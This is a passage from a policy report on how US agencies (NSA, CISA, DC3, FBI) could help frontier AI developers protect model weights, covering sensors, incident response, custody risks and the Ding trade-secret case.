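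NSA aims this service at small businesses, many of which have almost no IT staff, so a frontier developer would probably take longer to break into. The insider test could still show the developer, for example, whether a contractor's stolen password would let an attacker reach the model weights. But a company that already employs people to attack its own systems would gain much less than a small manufacturer does.

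Bickley described what the program reached at one company, so NSA evidently sees at least some of the results. For an AI developer, the results might include every step from an ordinary laptop to the most valuable servers. Horizon3.ai may also hold them, since it manages enrollment and runs the platform, according to its page *Fortifying the Defense Industrial Base (DIB)*. A foreign intelligence service would find either copy very useful.

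### Intelligence exchange

The fourth service gives a contractor's analysts a secure channel to NSA's analysts, where they receive non-public intelligence about attacks on the defense industry and can ask questions about it. In the 2024 fiscal year, NSA counted more than 800 such channels and about 35,000 exchanges across its industry partnerships.

NSA learns what the company has seen in its own network. An NSA official said the agency had combined information from contractors with intercepted communications, according to Defense Daily's *NSA Collaboration With DIB Paying Dividends For Cybersecurity In Other Sectors*. Morgan Adamski, a former director of the center, gives an example in AFCEA's *On Point*. The satellite company Viasat sent NSA technical indicators on February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. The indicators helped the agency understand an attack that the White House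 later blamed on Russia.

Information from one company can also protect another. A security company once told NSA about a campaign to trick contractors' employees, and NSA warned the contractors involved.

### Whether AI developers qualify

To qualify for NSA's free technical services, a company needs a Defense Department contract or subcontract, or access to the department's non-public information. NSA calls this "a very low barrier". About 1,000 companies had enrolled by 2024, and Infosecurity Magazine gave the same figure in August 2025. That is about 1 percent at most of the defense industrial base, which NSA puts at more than 100,000 companies.

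AI companies can qualify for these services as defense contractors. Infosecurity Magazine's examples of such contractors include AI companies whose models the department is adopting. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which would have made all four eligible. Anthropic's eligibility became less clear after its "supply chain risk" designation. The company may have kept some access to non-public information, because parts of NSA were still using Mythos 5 in June 2026. But a developer in a dispute over military use of its model could also lose its free security services.

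It is less clear whether the services would cover the systems where a developer trains its models and stores the weights. NSA's eligibility rule applies to the company and does not mention particular machines, but the Defense Department pays for the services to protect its own information. If a developer keeps that information in a small, separate environment for government customers, it cannot assume that NSA would also cover a training cluster that holds none of it.

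Even if NSA agreed, the services would not suit these systems very well. An outside scan cannot detect properly isolated storage, and machines that make no outside connections have no lookups to filter. An automated test would be more useful because it could check whether someone can get from the office network to the storage. If the developer rents its computers from a cloud company, that company would also have to cooperate, because the developer cannot give NSA permission to attack someone else's equipment.

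### The Defense Department's program and CISA's scans

The Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3) exchanges threat information with contractors separately from NSA. DC3 says the exchange produced 1,296 threat reports and 170,503 indicators in 2025. Its analysts also held 26 meetings and outreach sessions with companies. DC3 is building a platform that would send indicators to companies' computers automatically.

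DC3 also runs a program in which vetted outside researchers look for flaws in contractors' public-facing systems and report them. DC3's *DIB Support and Resources* says companies can take part without joining the exchange. The program could suit a developer that wants its websites tested without sending data from inside its network to the government.

A developer without military work can turn to CISA, which offers free scanning to critical infrastructure operators. The developer might qualify as part of the information technology sector. CISA regularly scans the internet addresses a company provides and sends it a report of what it finds. These scans miss the same things as NSA's.

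CISA also carries out deeper assessments, in which its staff test a network and recommend improvements. These take people and time, so CISA can do far fewer of them than scans and has to choose among the companies that ask. HSToday's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases 2025 Year in Review* notes that the agency's goals change from year to year with the threats and the administration's policies. A developer may therefore not remain a priority.

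### Permission to attack

A red team usually attacks without telling most of the defenders beforehand. In a purple-team exercise, the attackers and defenders work together. The attackers carry out one step, the defenders check whether they noticed it, and both sides adjust and try again.

The June memorandum lets agencies join developers in red-team exercises, but the ordinary free services for contractors are more modest. The closest is "adversary emulation", which consists of network mapping, vulnerability scanning and phishing tests, according to JD Supra, a legal commentary site. A capable intelligence service would attempt much more than this.

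A scan looks for possible ways into a network, while a red team breaks in and learns what it can reach, which employees hand over their passwords, and how long it takes anyone to notice. By the end, the team may have working logins and copies of internal documents. In a purple-team exercise, it also learns which of its actions set off alarms and how to avoid them. This should make a developer cautious about accepting a team from NSA, whose work includes breaking into networks, but that experience is also why the team would be useful.

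A test can also create new weaknesses. In November 2024, CISA described how its red team had broken into a critical infrastructure organization at that organization's request. The team got in through a hidden entry point that a different company's testers had left from an earlier exercise.

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime, so the two sides agree beforehand on which systems the team may attack, when and by what methods, and on who can stop the test. A developer could put a worthless file of the same size next to its weights and challenge the team to steal that file. If the team succeeded, the developer would know that its weights were vulnerable, and the government would never have had a copy of them. The developer could instead put the weight storage off limits, but then it would not learn whether its weights could be stolen, which is what it most needs to know.

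### NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center

NSA announced its AI Security Center in September 2023 and placed it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already had relationships with industry. According to Breaking Defense, Paul Nakasone, then NSA's director, said the United States had to make sure foreign actors could not steal its AI capabilities. NSA has since renamed the AI Security Center as the Super Intelligence Security Center.

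The center's mission is narrower than Nakasone's remark suggests. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* says the center promotes the secure development and use of AI within the defense industrial base and "national security systems", which are the government's military, intelligence and classified networks. In 2024, the center's first objective was to counter foreign threats to AI systems that the government would want to use on those networks.

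A frontier model can easily fall within that mission, because the government wants to use the best models. But the mission gives the center more reason to worry about sabotage than theft. If a foreign state secretly altered a model before NSA installed it, NSA's work would suffer. If the state only copied the weights, NSA's model would work as before, although the thieves could study their copy for ways to trick NSA's.

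The defense act for fiscal year 2025 required NSA to have the center and to develop guidance for national security systems and defense contractors. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), the following year's act also requires the NSA director to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation-states, and to work with outside organizations. NSA can issue this guidance in classified or unclassified form, so some of it may reach only people with clearances.

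Most of the center's visible work so far is written advice. Its first publication, in 2024, was for organizations that run AI systems built by someone else. In May 2025 it released guidance on protecting the data used to train and operate AI. In October 2026 it issued guidance with CISA, the Commerce Department's AI center and others. This guidance is more directly relevant to developers because, according to NSA, it covers how to prepare for and respond to incidents during training and evaluation.

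The center also helps the government use developers' models. In May 2026 Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defense organization, set up a task force with NSA to run commercial models on highly classified networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reports that most of the technical expertise was to come from the center. That work could improve a model's security inside the government without making the developer's own network safer.

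NSA says little about which developers it works with. When Kosiba discussed NSA's talks with developers in August 2026, he did not name the companies or confirm that any had given the agency an unreleased model, ExecutiveGov reports. Developers also help NSA. In December 2026, NSA told agencies to strengthen their encryption, partly because of what frontier developers had discovered about encryption weaknesses. The developers had shared those findings responsibly, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

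There is no public example of the center catching a foreign intelligence service inside a developer's network. With NSA's non-disclosure agreements in place, the public might not hear about one.

### Help and rules in the defense industry

Defense contractors can get more free help than almost any other companies, but they also have to follow binding rules. Those that hold certain sensitive military information must report a breach within 72 hours of discovering it. They must also preserve copies of the affected machines and give the Defense Department access for an investigation if it asks. The reports go to DC3, the same office that shares threat information with contractors.

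The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification assesses a company's defenses before an incident occurs. The requirements depend on how sensitive the company's information is. The middle of the three levels has 110 requirements, and many contractors at that level need an outside assessor to confirm that they meet them. A company cannot win a contract without the certification that the contract requires.

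Contractors that use NSA's services do not have to report incidents to the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, although NSA reminds them that any reporting duties in their contracts still apply.

The Defense Department has alternated between offering contractors help and imposing rules on them. It began exchanging threat information with a few contractors in the late 2000s and expanded this help in a 2011 trial. The 72-hour reporting rule followed in 2013. When NSA opened its center in 2020, the department had required contractors to meet security standards for several years but had largely relied on their own statements that they complied. It began writing the certification into contracts in November 2025.

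The early history gives some support to the view that voluntary help leads to rules. Officials learned about contractors' breaches through a voluntary program, and a few years later the department made reporting compulsory. But officials had plenty of other reasons to act, including the theft of the F-35 plans, and might well have written the same rule without the program.

NSA's services fit the opposite explanation better. The agency advertises them partly as a way to comply with rules that already existed, and lists which requirements each one supports. The two scanning and testing services, for example, help a contractor show that it looks for vulnerabilities and fixes them. Free help makes it easier for a small company to comply with an expensive rule.

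In both periods the government's power came from the contract. A contractor that declines all four NSA services has the same duties as one that accepts them. This is somewhat reassuring for developers worried about regulation, because there is no sign that accepting NSA's help subjected a contractor to additional rules.

The same history suggests that voluntary help will not make rules unnecessary. After years of voluntary sharing, the Defense Department still decided that it needed compulsory reporting, then security standards, and finally outside assessors to check that contractors met them. One reason may be that only a small share of contractors enrolled in NSA's services. Many of the others may not have heard of the offer, or may have bought something similar, but a foreign intelligence service looking for an easy target still had many companies to choose from. Low enrollment might be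 less of a problem among frontier AI developers, because there are few enough for an agency to approach each one directly.

Developers that sell to the military may soon face binding security requirements. Section 1513 of the 2026 defense act requires the Defense Department to develop them for the AI companies it buys from, building on existing frameworks such as the certification program. A developer could avoid the requirements by giving up its military contracts, but it would then probably lose NSA's free services.

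## Government sensors and incident responders inside company networks

NSA's free services mostly show the agency the edges of a company's network. An agency sees much more if it installs a sensor inside the network or sends staff to investigate a break-in. This help can catch an intruder the company has missed. It can also give the agency enough access to copy a developer's model weights, perhaps without anyone intending it.

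### How a network sensor works

A network sensor is a computer that receives a copy of the traffic passing one point in a network. The company makes the copy by splitting the signal in a cable or setting a switch to duplicate the traffic. Because the sensor works from a copy, a fault in it doesn't interrupt the company's work, but the sensor usually can't block an attack and can only raise an alarm.

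Data travels in packets, which are groups of bits that carry the data along with an address and control information (DHS, 2019). A sensor can record only the packets' addresses, times and sizes, or it can also record the data inside them.

Recording network traffic without its contents produces flow records, which, like an itemized phone bill, list which two addresses communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged. Flow records are quite useful for detecting the theft of model weights because the weights are so large. Sending one terabyte over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes, and a transfer that size to an unfamiliar address would stand out. A patient thief could instead send 10 gigabytes a day, which might pass for an ordinary backup, and finish in 100 days.

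A sensor that also reads the contents of network traffic can recognize malware or an attacker's commands. The government has done this with its own traffic. In a privacy assessment of one federal program, DHS described hiring internet providers to inspect the contents of agencies' packets in near real time.

Encryption hides the contents of a packet but not its address, its size or when it was sent. If an engineer visits a website, the sensor can usually identify the site but not what she read there. However, some companies decrypt their employees' traffic at a gateway to check it for malware. A sensor placed where the traffic is readable can inspect everything the gateway can.

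Traffic inside a company's network may be unencrypted. CISA reports that its sensors once detected a partner's machines sending login details in plain text because of a configuration mistake. The partner presumably wanted to know about the mistake, but the episode also shows that a government sensor can pick up passwords.

The sensor may send the agency all its records or only those that match a known threat. Or it may keep all its records on the company's premises and let the agency's analysts submit searches. Sending everything exposes the most company data, but it lets analysts search old records when they learn of a new attack.

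### CyberSentry and the utilities' program

CyberSentry is CISA's program for monitoring critical infrastructure from the inside. The Department of Energy and electric utilities developed a similar program, the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP). In 2014 the department handed management of CRISP to the E-ISAC, the electricity industry's information-sharing center.

| | CyberSentry | CRISP |
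|---|---|---|
| Who provides the device | CISA, free of charge | The program, for a fee |
| Who analyzes the data | CISA and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | The E-ISAC, the Energy Department and a national laboratory |
| Who owns the data | Depends on the partner's agreement with CISA | The participant |
| How long the data is kept | No period in CISA's program description | No period in the E-ISAC's guide |
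| How a company leaves | By withdrawing consent | By ending its participation |

The rows on data retention and leaving a program are the least clear, though they matter a great deal to a developer. CISA's *CyberSentry Program* explains that an agreement governs each partnership, but gives no exit procedure. A company that withdraws its consent should be able to have the sensor removed, but the agreement determines whether CISA must also delete the data already collected. Under the terms in E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026), participants in CRISP keep ownership of their data, which gives them a better argument for deletion but doesn't guarantee it. Who can log in to the devices and change what they record matters more than who owns them.

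CISA (2023) requires CyberSentry partners to provide "in-depth network traffic and other telemetry", meaning automatic reports from their machines. CISA's analysts compare this data with sensitive government information about attackers. If they find a threat, they notify the partner and help fix the problem, but they send extra responders only if the partner asks. MeriTalk reports that partners also get their own dashboard.

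Broadband Breakfast's *National Laboratory Ceases Monitoring of U.S. Critical Infrastructure for Cyberthreats* explains that Livermore's analysts look for new kinds of attack, while CISA concentrates on threats it already knows about. In 2022 the laboratory found Chinese surveillance cameras hidden in infrastructure systems, according to IT Brew's *Experts urge action on OT as key partnerships face expiration* (2025). The laboratory stopped its work in July 2025 for lack of funding, though CISA told Cybersecurity Dive that the program was still "fully operational".

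CISA has published accounts of several successes, and an AI developer would welcome the same kind of help. In one case, CISA analysts noticed an attacker taking data from a partner's network. They sent the partner a report within a few hours of the break-in, and the partner isolated the infected machines. In other cases, they traced malware to a laptop that someone had plugged in, or helped stop unauthorized activity by employees.

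CISA's best-known example is the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers secretly altered the company's software updates. After the attack became known, CISA searched the data from all its CyberSentry partners and worked out within hours which were at risk. But it was FireEye, a private security company and one of the victims, that discovered the hackers, who had by then been inside many networks for months. CISA's examples also don't include a count of the attacks its sensors missed.

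Participants in CRISP deliver more than 80 percent of the country's electricity, according to PNNL, a national laboratory with a lead role in the program. Their sensors send data for analysis with both classified and unclassified tools, and participants receive alerts and sometimes a briefing about their own site.

The E-ISAC is part of NERC, the organization that enforces reliability rules for the power grid, so utilities, like AI developers, worry that an organization helping them might also punish them. The E-ISAC's code of conduct separates it from NERC's enforcement staff, and the E-ISAC needs a member's explicit consent before disclosing information that identifies the member. Many utilities take part, which suggests companies will accept sensors on these terms. AI developers may be harder to persuade, though, because utilities are used to close supervision.

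Neither program was designed for AI developers. CRISP is for energy companies and organizations that support them. The law that created CyberSentry, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6*, covers owners of industrial control systems that support critical national functions. A large AI data center uses such systems to control its power and cooling, so CISA might be able to monitor those and the computers that support them. Using the same law to monitor the servers that hold the model weights would be hard to justify.

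Developers with defense contracts can also use ENSITE, a program run by the Defense Department's DC3 to place sensors at contractors. One of DC3's partners surveys the company's network and provides a terms-of-service agreement, then helps the company install a suitable sensor. The company and DC3's analysts watch the dashboard together.

### Incident response by consent

When a company asks CISA to investigate a break-in, it signs a request for technical assistance, which authorizes the agency's staff to work on the company's systems. The FBI has its own form for consent to search a computer. A developer's lawyers should agree on the details in advance, including which machines the responders may examine and what they may take away, so that nobody has to negotiate them during an intrusion.

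Responders often start by making images, which are exact copies of a machine's drive or memory. A disk image contains everything on the drive, including deleted files that have not yet been overwritten. A memory image contains what the machine was working on at that moment, such as running programs, open documents, passwords and encryption keys. Most of this disappears when the machine loses power, and some malware exists only in memory, so responders want the memory image before anyone restarts it.

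Responders may also ask for administrator credentials, which let them search hundreds of machines at once. Creating new accounts for them is safer than sharing existing ones, because the company can then tell the responders' activity apart from the intruder's and close the accounts when the work is over.

A responder doesn't always have to take the images. Under the rules DC3 outlines, defense contractors make the required images themselves after a breach and hold them for 90 days in case the Defense Department asks for them. An AI developer could offer an agency a similar arrangement and let responders examine the images at the developer's offices.

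CISA's incident responders mainly want to get the intruder out. FBI agents are also criminal investigators, so they want to identify the intruder too, and might prefer to keep watching for another week. Federal wiretap law lets a network's owner authorize investigators to intercept an intruder's communications without a warrant, as long as they don't collect anyone else's. A week could be far too long for a developer whose model weights are at risk, and the developer can refuse to wait.

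The FBI may need to keep its evidence until a trial and any appeals are over. The defendant's lawyers can also demand to examine evidence that is important to their case. If prosecutors charge an engineer with copying a model's weights, for example, his lawyers might insist that their own expert examine the file to check that it is the model. Prosecutors could try to prove the match with the file's fingerprint instead, and a judge can restrict who sees the file, but the developer would no longer make these decisions.

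A company that withdraws consent may not get the evidence back. In 2009 a federal court in Florida let the FBI use a copy it had made of a computer's drive with the owner's consent, even though he had since withdrawn that consent. A company can ask a court to return its property, but the court may allow the government to keep copies. The 2015 sharing act's limits on use probably wouldn't help much either, because most of a disk image is not "necessary to describe or identify" a threat and so falls outside them.

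### Clean-up under a warrant

The FBI can also act on a company's machines without asking the company. In early 2021, hackers used flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs companies' email, to plant web shells on thousands of servers. A web shell is a small hidden program that lets an intruder send a server commands over the internet. Microsoft blamed the first attacks on a Chinese state group. Many owners removed the web shells, but hundreds failed to.

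In April 2021 a federal court in Texas authorized the FBI to remove the remaining web shells from hacked servers. Agents connected to each server through the hackers' web shell, copied the shell as evidence, and issued a command to delete it. They didn't fix the flaws or look for other malware, so owners still had to do both. The FBI tried to notify the owners of the operation afterwards, by email or through their internet providers.

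The second operation concerned PlugX, malware that a Chinese state-backed group had used to steal information. French police and the security company Sekoia had worked out how to make it delete itself. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the FBI used nine warrants to send the deletion command to infected computers in the United States and removed PlugX from about 4,258 of them. The Justice Department said the FBI had tested the command beforehand and had collected no content from the computers. Again, the owners learned about the operation later, through their internet providers.

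In one respect, these owners had more protection than a company that signs a vague consent form, because a judge had approved exactly what the FBI could do and each warrant had an end date. But the limits were legal rather than technical, since a web shell that can delete one file can usually read others too. The owners also had no chance to object.

So turning down the government's help would not necessarily keep the FBI off a developer's infected server. But these operations are poor evidence that the FBI would use such a clean-up to take model weights, because in both the agents removed the hackers' programs and left the owners' data alone.

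### Four places for a developer to accept a sensor

A developer that learns a foreign intelligence service wants to steal its model weights might invite a government agency to help watch for intruders. The agency could do this in four places.

| Placement | Staff communications | Users' conversations | Research code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office network boundary | Who contacts which service, and content if the traffic is readable | No | Only if someone sends it out in readable form | Only if someone sends them out in readable form |
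| Cloud account logs | Names, logins and working hours | No, unless the logs include prompts | File and project names | Location and size |
| Training cluster | Very little | Only if they are in the training data | Some or all | Yes, in pieces |
| Software on the servers that run the model | Very little | Yes | The code that runs the model | Yes |

A sensor at the office network boundary monitors traffic between employees' computers and the internet. It could detect malware communicating with its operator or a large upload to an unfamiliar address. It would probably miss the theft of model weights directly from a cloud data center, because that traffic would never pass through the office.

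Cloud companies log who signs in, which machines they start, and which stored files they open. An agency with these logs could notice a suspicious login to the storage that holds a model's weights without seeing the weights themselves. It would still learn a lot about the business, such as how many chips the developer rents and roughly when the developer starts a big training run.

This is the best of the four placements, because it covers the most valuable storage and reveals little of its contents. But the developer has to set the permissions carefully, because a broad "read-only" permission may let the agency read the stored files as well as the logs, and anyone who can read the weights can copy them.

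During training, thousands of chips in a cluster constantly exchange numbers, including pieces of the model's weights and the corrections to them. Developers may leave this traffic unencrypted to save time. A sensor that recorded its contents could therefore capture parts of the model, though storing more than a fraction of the traffic would be impractical. Flow records, which omit the contents, would be safer, but the pattern of traffic between machines might still reveal how the developer divides up its training, an algorithmic insight that a rival would want.

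If the agency also put software on the machines, it could read the training code. The developer would do better to run its own sensor on them and send the agency only the alerts.

Encryption protects a user's question on its way to the server that runs the model, but the server has to decrypt the question before the model can answer it. Security software with full administrator rights on that server could read the question, the answer and the model's weights. Such software often also lets its operator fetch files or run commands remotely.

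Whether this placement gives the agency custody depends on who controls the software. If the developer has to approve every command and update, the agency only receives reports. The agency has custody if it can send commands without the developer's approval, because it then controls machines that hold the weights, even if it never copies anything. A faulty update could also crash the servers. In July 2024, one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

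### When a memory image becomes custody

An agency could get the weights without permanent software on these servers if its responders take a memory image after a break-in. A model with a trillion one-byte weights occupies about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of one server with eight AI chips of 192 gigabytes each. A model too large for one server would be spread across several.

An ordinary memory image might contain all the weights, some of them or none. Forensic tools normally copy a server's main memory, while a running model's weights are in the AI chips' separate memory. But the weights often pass through main memory when the server loads the model, and copies may remain there.

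An agency helping a developer takes custody of the developer's model when a complete, readable set of weights reaches storage the agency controls, even if the responders were looking for malware and never notice the weights. To run the model, they would also need its architecture and supporting software, but both are probably in the same forensic image.

An agency that holds only a fragment of a model's weights does not have custody of the model, since nobody can run a model with half its weights missing. But if the model is spread over four servers and the agency takes an image of each, it may have the whole model. A disk image of encrypted weights is useless without the key, but a memory image of the same server may well contain the key, so an agency that takes both images may well have custody.

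The developer can avoid this by having the responders save the image on a machine it controls and search it there, so that they would leave with only the malware, the attacker's addresses and their notes. The developer could also remove the model from the server before anyone makes the image, but removing it changes the memory and could destroy the traces the responders are looking for.

Administrator credentials need the same care. A responder who can log in to a server that stores model weights does not have custody of them as long as the developer can close the account and block large transfers. Without those two safeguards, the responder could take custody with a single command.

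### The surveillance objection

A sensor on a company's network can also let the agency watch employees, customers and the people who write to them, none of whom consented. The police would normally need a warrant or other legal process to read their messages. This objection is particularly strong for an AI developer because people confide so much in chatbots. Foreign customers might leave if they heard that an American agency had a sensor near their conversations.

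Federal law generally forbids companies that provide communication or computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of their users' communications, with exceptions that include protecting the company's own rights or property. PolicyRisk's *Cybersentry Program* reproduces the program's legal text, which includes a clause denying the government access to anything this law protects. A chatbot may well count as a service covered by this law, but a developer would be unwise to rely on that until a court has decided.

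A company can also limit what an agency sees by running the sensor itself and deciding what to share. State and local governments have tried something close to this with Albert, a sensor that the nonprofit CIS operates for them. They paid for about 80 percent of the sensors themselves, and CIS shared alerts and flow records from those sensors with federal agencies only if the government hosting the sensor explicitly agreed. CISA could request the full data from the other 20 percent, which were federally funded. Frontier developers can easily afford their own sensors, so they don't need to give up the choice of what to share to save money.

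Another way is to put a private company between the agency and the network. DHS's *Joint Cybersecurity Services Pilot (JCSP)* (2012) describes a trial that extended an earlier one for defense contractors. The trial led to Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, in which the government gave secret indicators to approved providers. CISA (2021) described how the providers used these to block malicious domain names, filter email and look for suspicious flow records on their customers' networks. This arrangement lets the agency contribute what it knows without watching the traffic itself, although it also learns less.

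Private incident responders can do the same after a break-in. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2015 sharing act lets a company have another company monitor its systems. Companies also commonly hire outside investigators. The responders could examine the memory image and give the FBI only the indicators. The developer would have to trust them with whatever the image contained, but it could sue them if they misused it.

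Filtering the data before it leaves the company would reduce exposure further, but only partial versions seem to have been tried. Dark Reading's *Feds To Test Cybersecurity System* reports that in one federal pilot the government promised to store only traffic connected to a threat, but it did the filtering itself, on its own agencies' traffic. The Department of Energy planned a pilot that would collect "raw or refined" data from utilities' control systems, which suggests that some processing could happen first. Filtering can also discard the record that would have exposed a previously unknown attack. The developer could keep the unfiltered records for a year and search them when a new warning arrived.

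A developer should also be able to check what the agency's analysts have looked at. Some cloud companies already give each customer a log of every time company staff open the customer's data. The closest equivalent in a government program is probably the dashboard that CyberSentry partners receive, but it lists threats and doesn't show which files an analyst opened.

Fixed end dates have mostly applied to programs rather than to the data they collect. CISA's legal authority to run CyberSentry ends in December 2028. The federal pilot went further and let the government keep the data for only one year after the pilot ended. A developer should ask for one date for removing the sensor and another for deleting the records. The deletion date is much harder to enforce, because the developer cannot search an agency's computers for forgotten copies.

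## FBI outreach and its effect on hiring

A network sensor can easily miss an engineer who copies files he needs for his job. The FBI might learn about him elsewhere, perhaps from an informant or an investigation of the foreign company paying him. It can then warn the developer through its ordinary outreach to companies, which puts them under no legal obligation. But such a warning is about a person, who may lose his job if the developer acts on it.

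### How the FBI reaches companies

Each of the FBI's 56 field offices has at least one private sector coordinator, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The coordinator is a company's regular contact at the bureau. If a developer's security chief finds that an engineer has been hiding a second job in Beijing, she can call the coordinator, who refers her to the agents who investigate such cases.

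The bureau also reaches companies through two membership networks. InfraGard had 77 local chapters and tens of thousands of members in 2022, according to the FBI, and each chapter works with the field office in its region. The Domestic Security Alliance Council (DSAC) had more than 600 member companies that year. DSAC's *Field Office Connectivity* explains that coordinators arrange meetings for members and send them reports about threats, including insider threats.

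InfraGard has too many members for the FBI to share real secrets through it. KrebsOnSecurity reported that in December 2022 a hacker joined by posing as a company's chief executive and offered to sell the contact details of more than 80,000 members. The FBI can give more sensitive information in a defensive briefing, in which agents tell a likely target about a threat so that it can protect itself. The most sensitive outreach is a warning about a named person. The table gives an invented example of each kind of outreach.

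| Channel | Who hears it | What a developer might learn |
|---|---|---|
| InfraGard meeting | Members of the local chapter | Foreign spies are posing as recruiters |
| DSAC report | Security staff at member companies | Which consulting firms the false recruiters claim to work for |
| Defensive briefing | A few executives at one company | A foreign service wants to recruit someone on the team that trains the models |
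| Warning about a named person | One or two people | A particular engineer has met an intelligence officer |

The FBI promised in its September 2026 cyber strategy to notify victims directly when it learns that someone is targeting their devices, networks or accounts. It also told every field office to prioritize building relationships with local businesses. The promise does not mention suspicious employees, and warning a company about one is a harder decision. If the company reacts clumsily, the suspect will realize that someone is watching him, and the FBI may lose the case.

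### What agents may disclose and what they want back

Federal rules limit what FBI agents can tell a company about its staff. Intelligence agencies can share information about "United States persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The current procedures, set out in the Department of Justice's *The Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations* (2008), let agents share information outside the government when necessary to prevent a crime or a threat to national security, which would cover many warnings about spies. The Privacy Act of 1974 also restricts the release of government records about citizens and permanent residents, though it has many exceptions.

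An engineer on a temporary work visa has less protection under these privacy rules, although she is more likely than a citizen to come under suspicion. Secrecy often limits agents more than privacy law does. An agent cannot show classified evidence to a security chief who lacks a clearance, or reveal what a witness told a grand jury. The agent may therefore be allowed to name the engineer but not to explain why she is under suspicion.

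In return, the FBI mostly wants information from companies. Shannon Rose, a unit chief in its Office of Private Sector, told the Chamber of Commerce that a company might report an employee who could be trying to sell information to a competitor or a foreign adversary. An agent already interested in an employee may ask for that person's badge records or personnel file. The company can volunteer many such records or insist on a subpoena. The agent may also ask the company to leave the suspect in the job and say nothing, which is risky if the job includes access to model weights.

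### Reports of tighter screening

The best-known evidence that espionage fears have changed hiring at AI developers is a Financial Times report of June 19, 2024, *Silicon Valley steps up staff screening over Chinese espionage threat*. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, the Financial Times cited unnamed people who worked with the companies in reporting that Google and OpenAI were screening staff and applicants more closely. The venture capital firm Sequoia had encouraged some of the companies it invests in to do the same.

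In its account of the report, Asia Financial notes that the change followed two years of increasingly urgent warnings from Washington, so it is plausible that government outreach had an effect. But Sequoia also had reason to be careful because lawmakers had questioned it the year before about its investments in Chinese technology.

A year later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its vetting again. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI sped up its security changes after DeepSeek released a model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. This release by a competitor may have worried OpenAI's managers more than any briefing did.

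### The Ding case

Thiergart gives Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, as an example of an insider. Ding took designs for Google's AI chips and for the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, but no model weights. These designs are among the trade secrets a company needs to train a large model.

According to the Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied text from the files into the Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Google used software to watch for suspicious transfers and compared employees' logins with their badge records, but it did not notice what he was doing. While he was in China, an intern scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was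 at work.

Google caught him in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second account. He told a company investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7. On December 29 Google learned that he had presented himself to investors there as the head of a Chinese AI company. Its investigators only then went through his older network activity and found the first 500 files. The FBI searched for evidence on January 6, the day before his flight.

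Nothing in the indictment suggests that the FBI had warned Google about Ding. A warning could have helped, because he pitched his company at an investor conference in Beijing five weeks before Google heard about it, but by then he had already taken most of the files. To stop him earlier, the bureau would have needed to know in mid-2022 that a Chinese startup had offered him a job. Vetting him as an applicant would probably have achieved nothing, since Google hired him in 2019 and he began copying files three years later.

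The FBI's powers mattered more after Google found the uploads, because agents could search Ding's private accounts under a warrant. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official calling it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

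On August 20 the judge threw out the seven espionage counts, half of that verdict, because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, as The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports. Ding had been dealing with Chinese companies, and The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a company in China is not the same as the Chinese state. Prosecutors could not prove this link even after a search of his accounts and an 11-day trial, so a developer should be cautious about assuming one from an FBI agent's hint.

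On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison, less one day. He also ordered him to pay over $189,000 in restitution, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has since sanctioned his business network. His lawyers argued that the publicity and the harm the case had already done him were enough to deter others. A sentence this short might not deter an engineer offered a fortune by a foreign company, though losing his career might.

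### Pressure from Congress

On April 29, 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They cited Ding's conviction and asked how each company vets and monitors people with special access. They also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs, how many of them can access the weights or related assets, and which roles, if any, it closes to them. The full list is in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

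The senators asked the companies what help they would like from the government and did not tell them to stop hiring Chinese engineers. But a chief executive who has to report how many Chinese nationals work near the model weights may well feel that a smaller number would look better. The letters carry more weight because the Senate Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs and which oversees the FBI, published *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*.

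In July former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American counterintelligence had not kept up. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said counterterrorism work after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American companies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) adds that the White House had given the FBI and the intelligence agencies a specific counterintelligence task for quantum research but nothing equivalent for AI.

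At a later hearing of the same committee, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called for help that begins before a crisis. His *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* proposed giving companies with strategically important technology designated counterintelligence contacts, voluntary security assessments and help with vetting. In his view, Washington often notices such a company only after it wins a defense contract or suffers a break-in.

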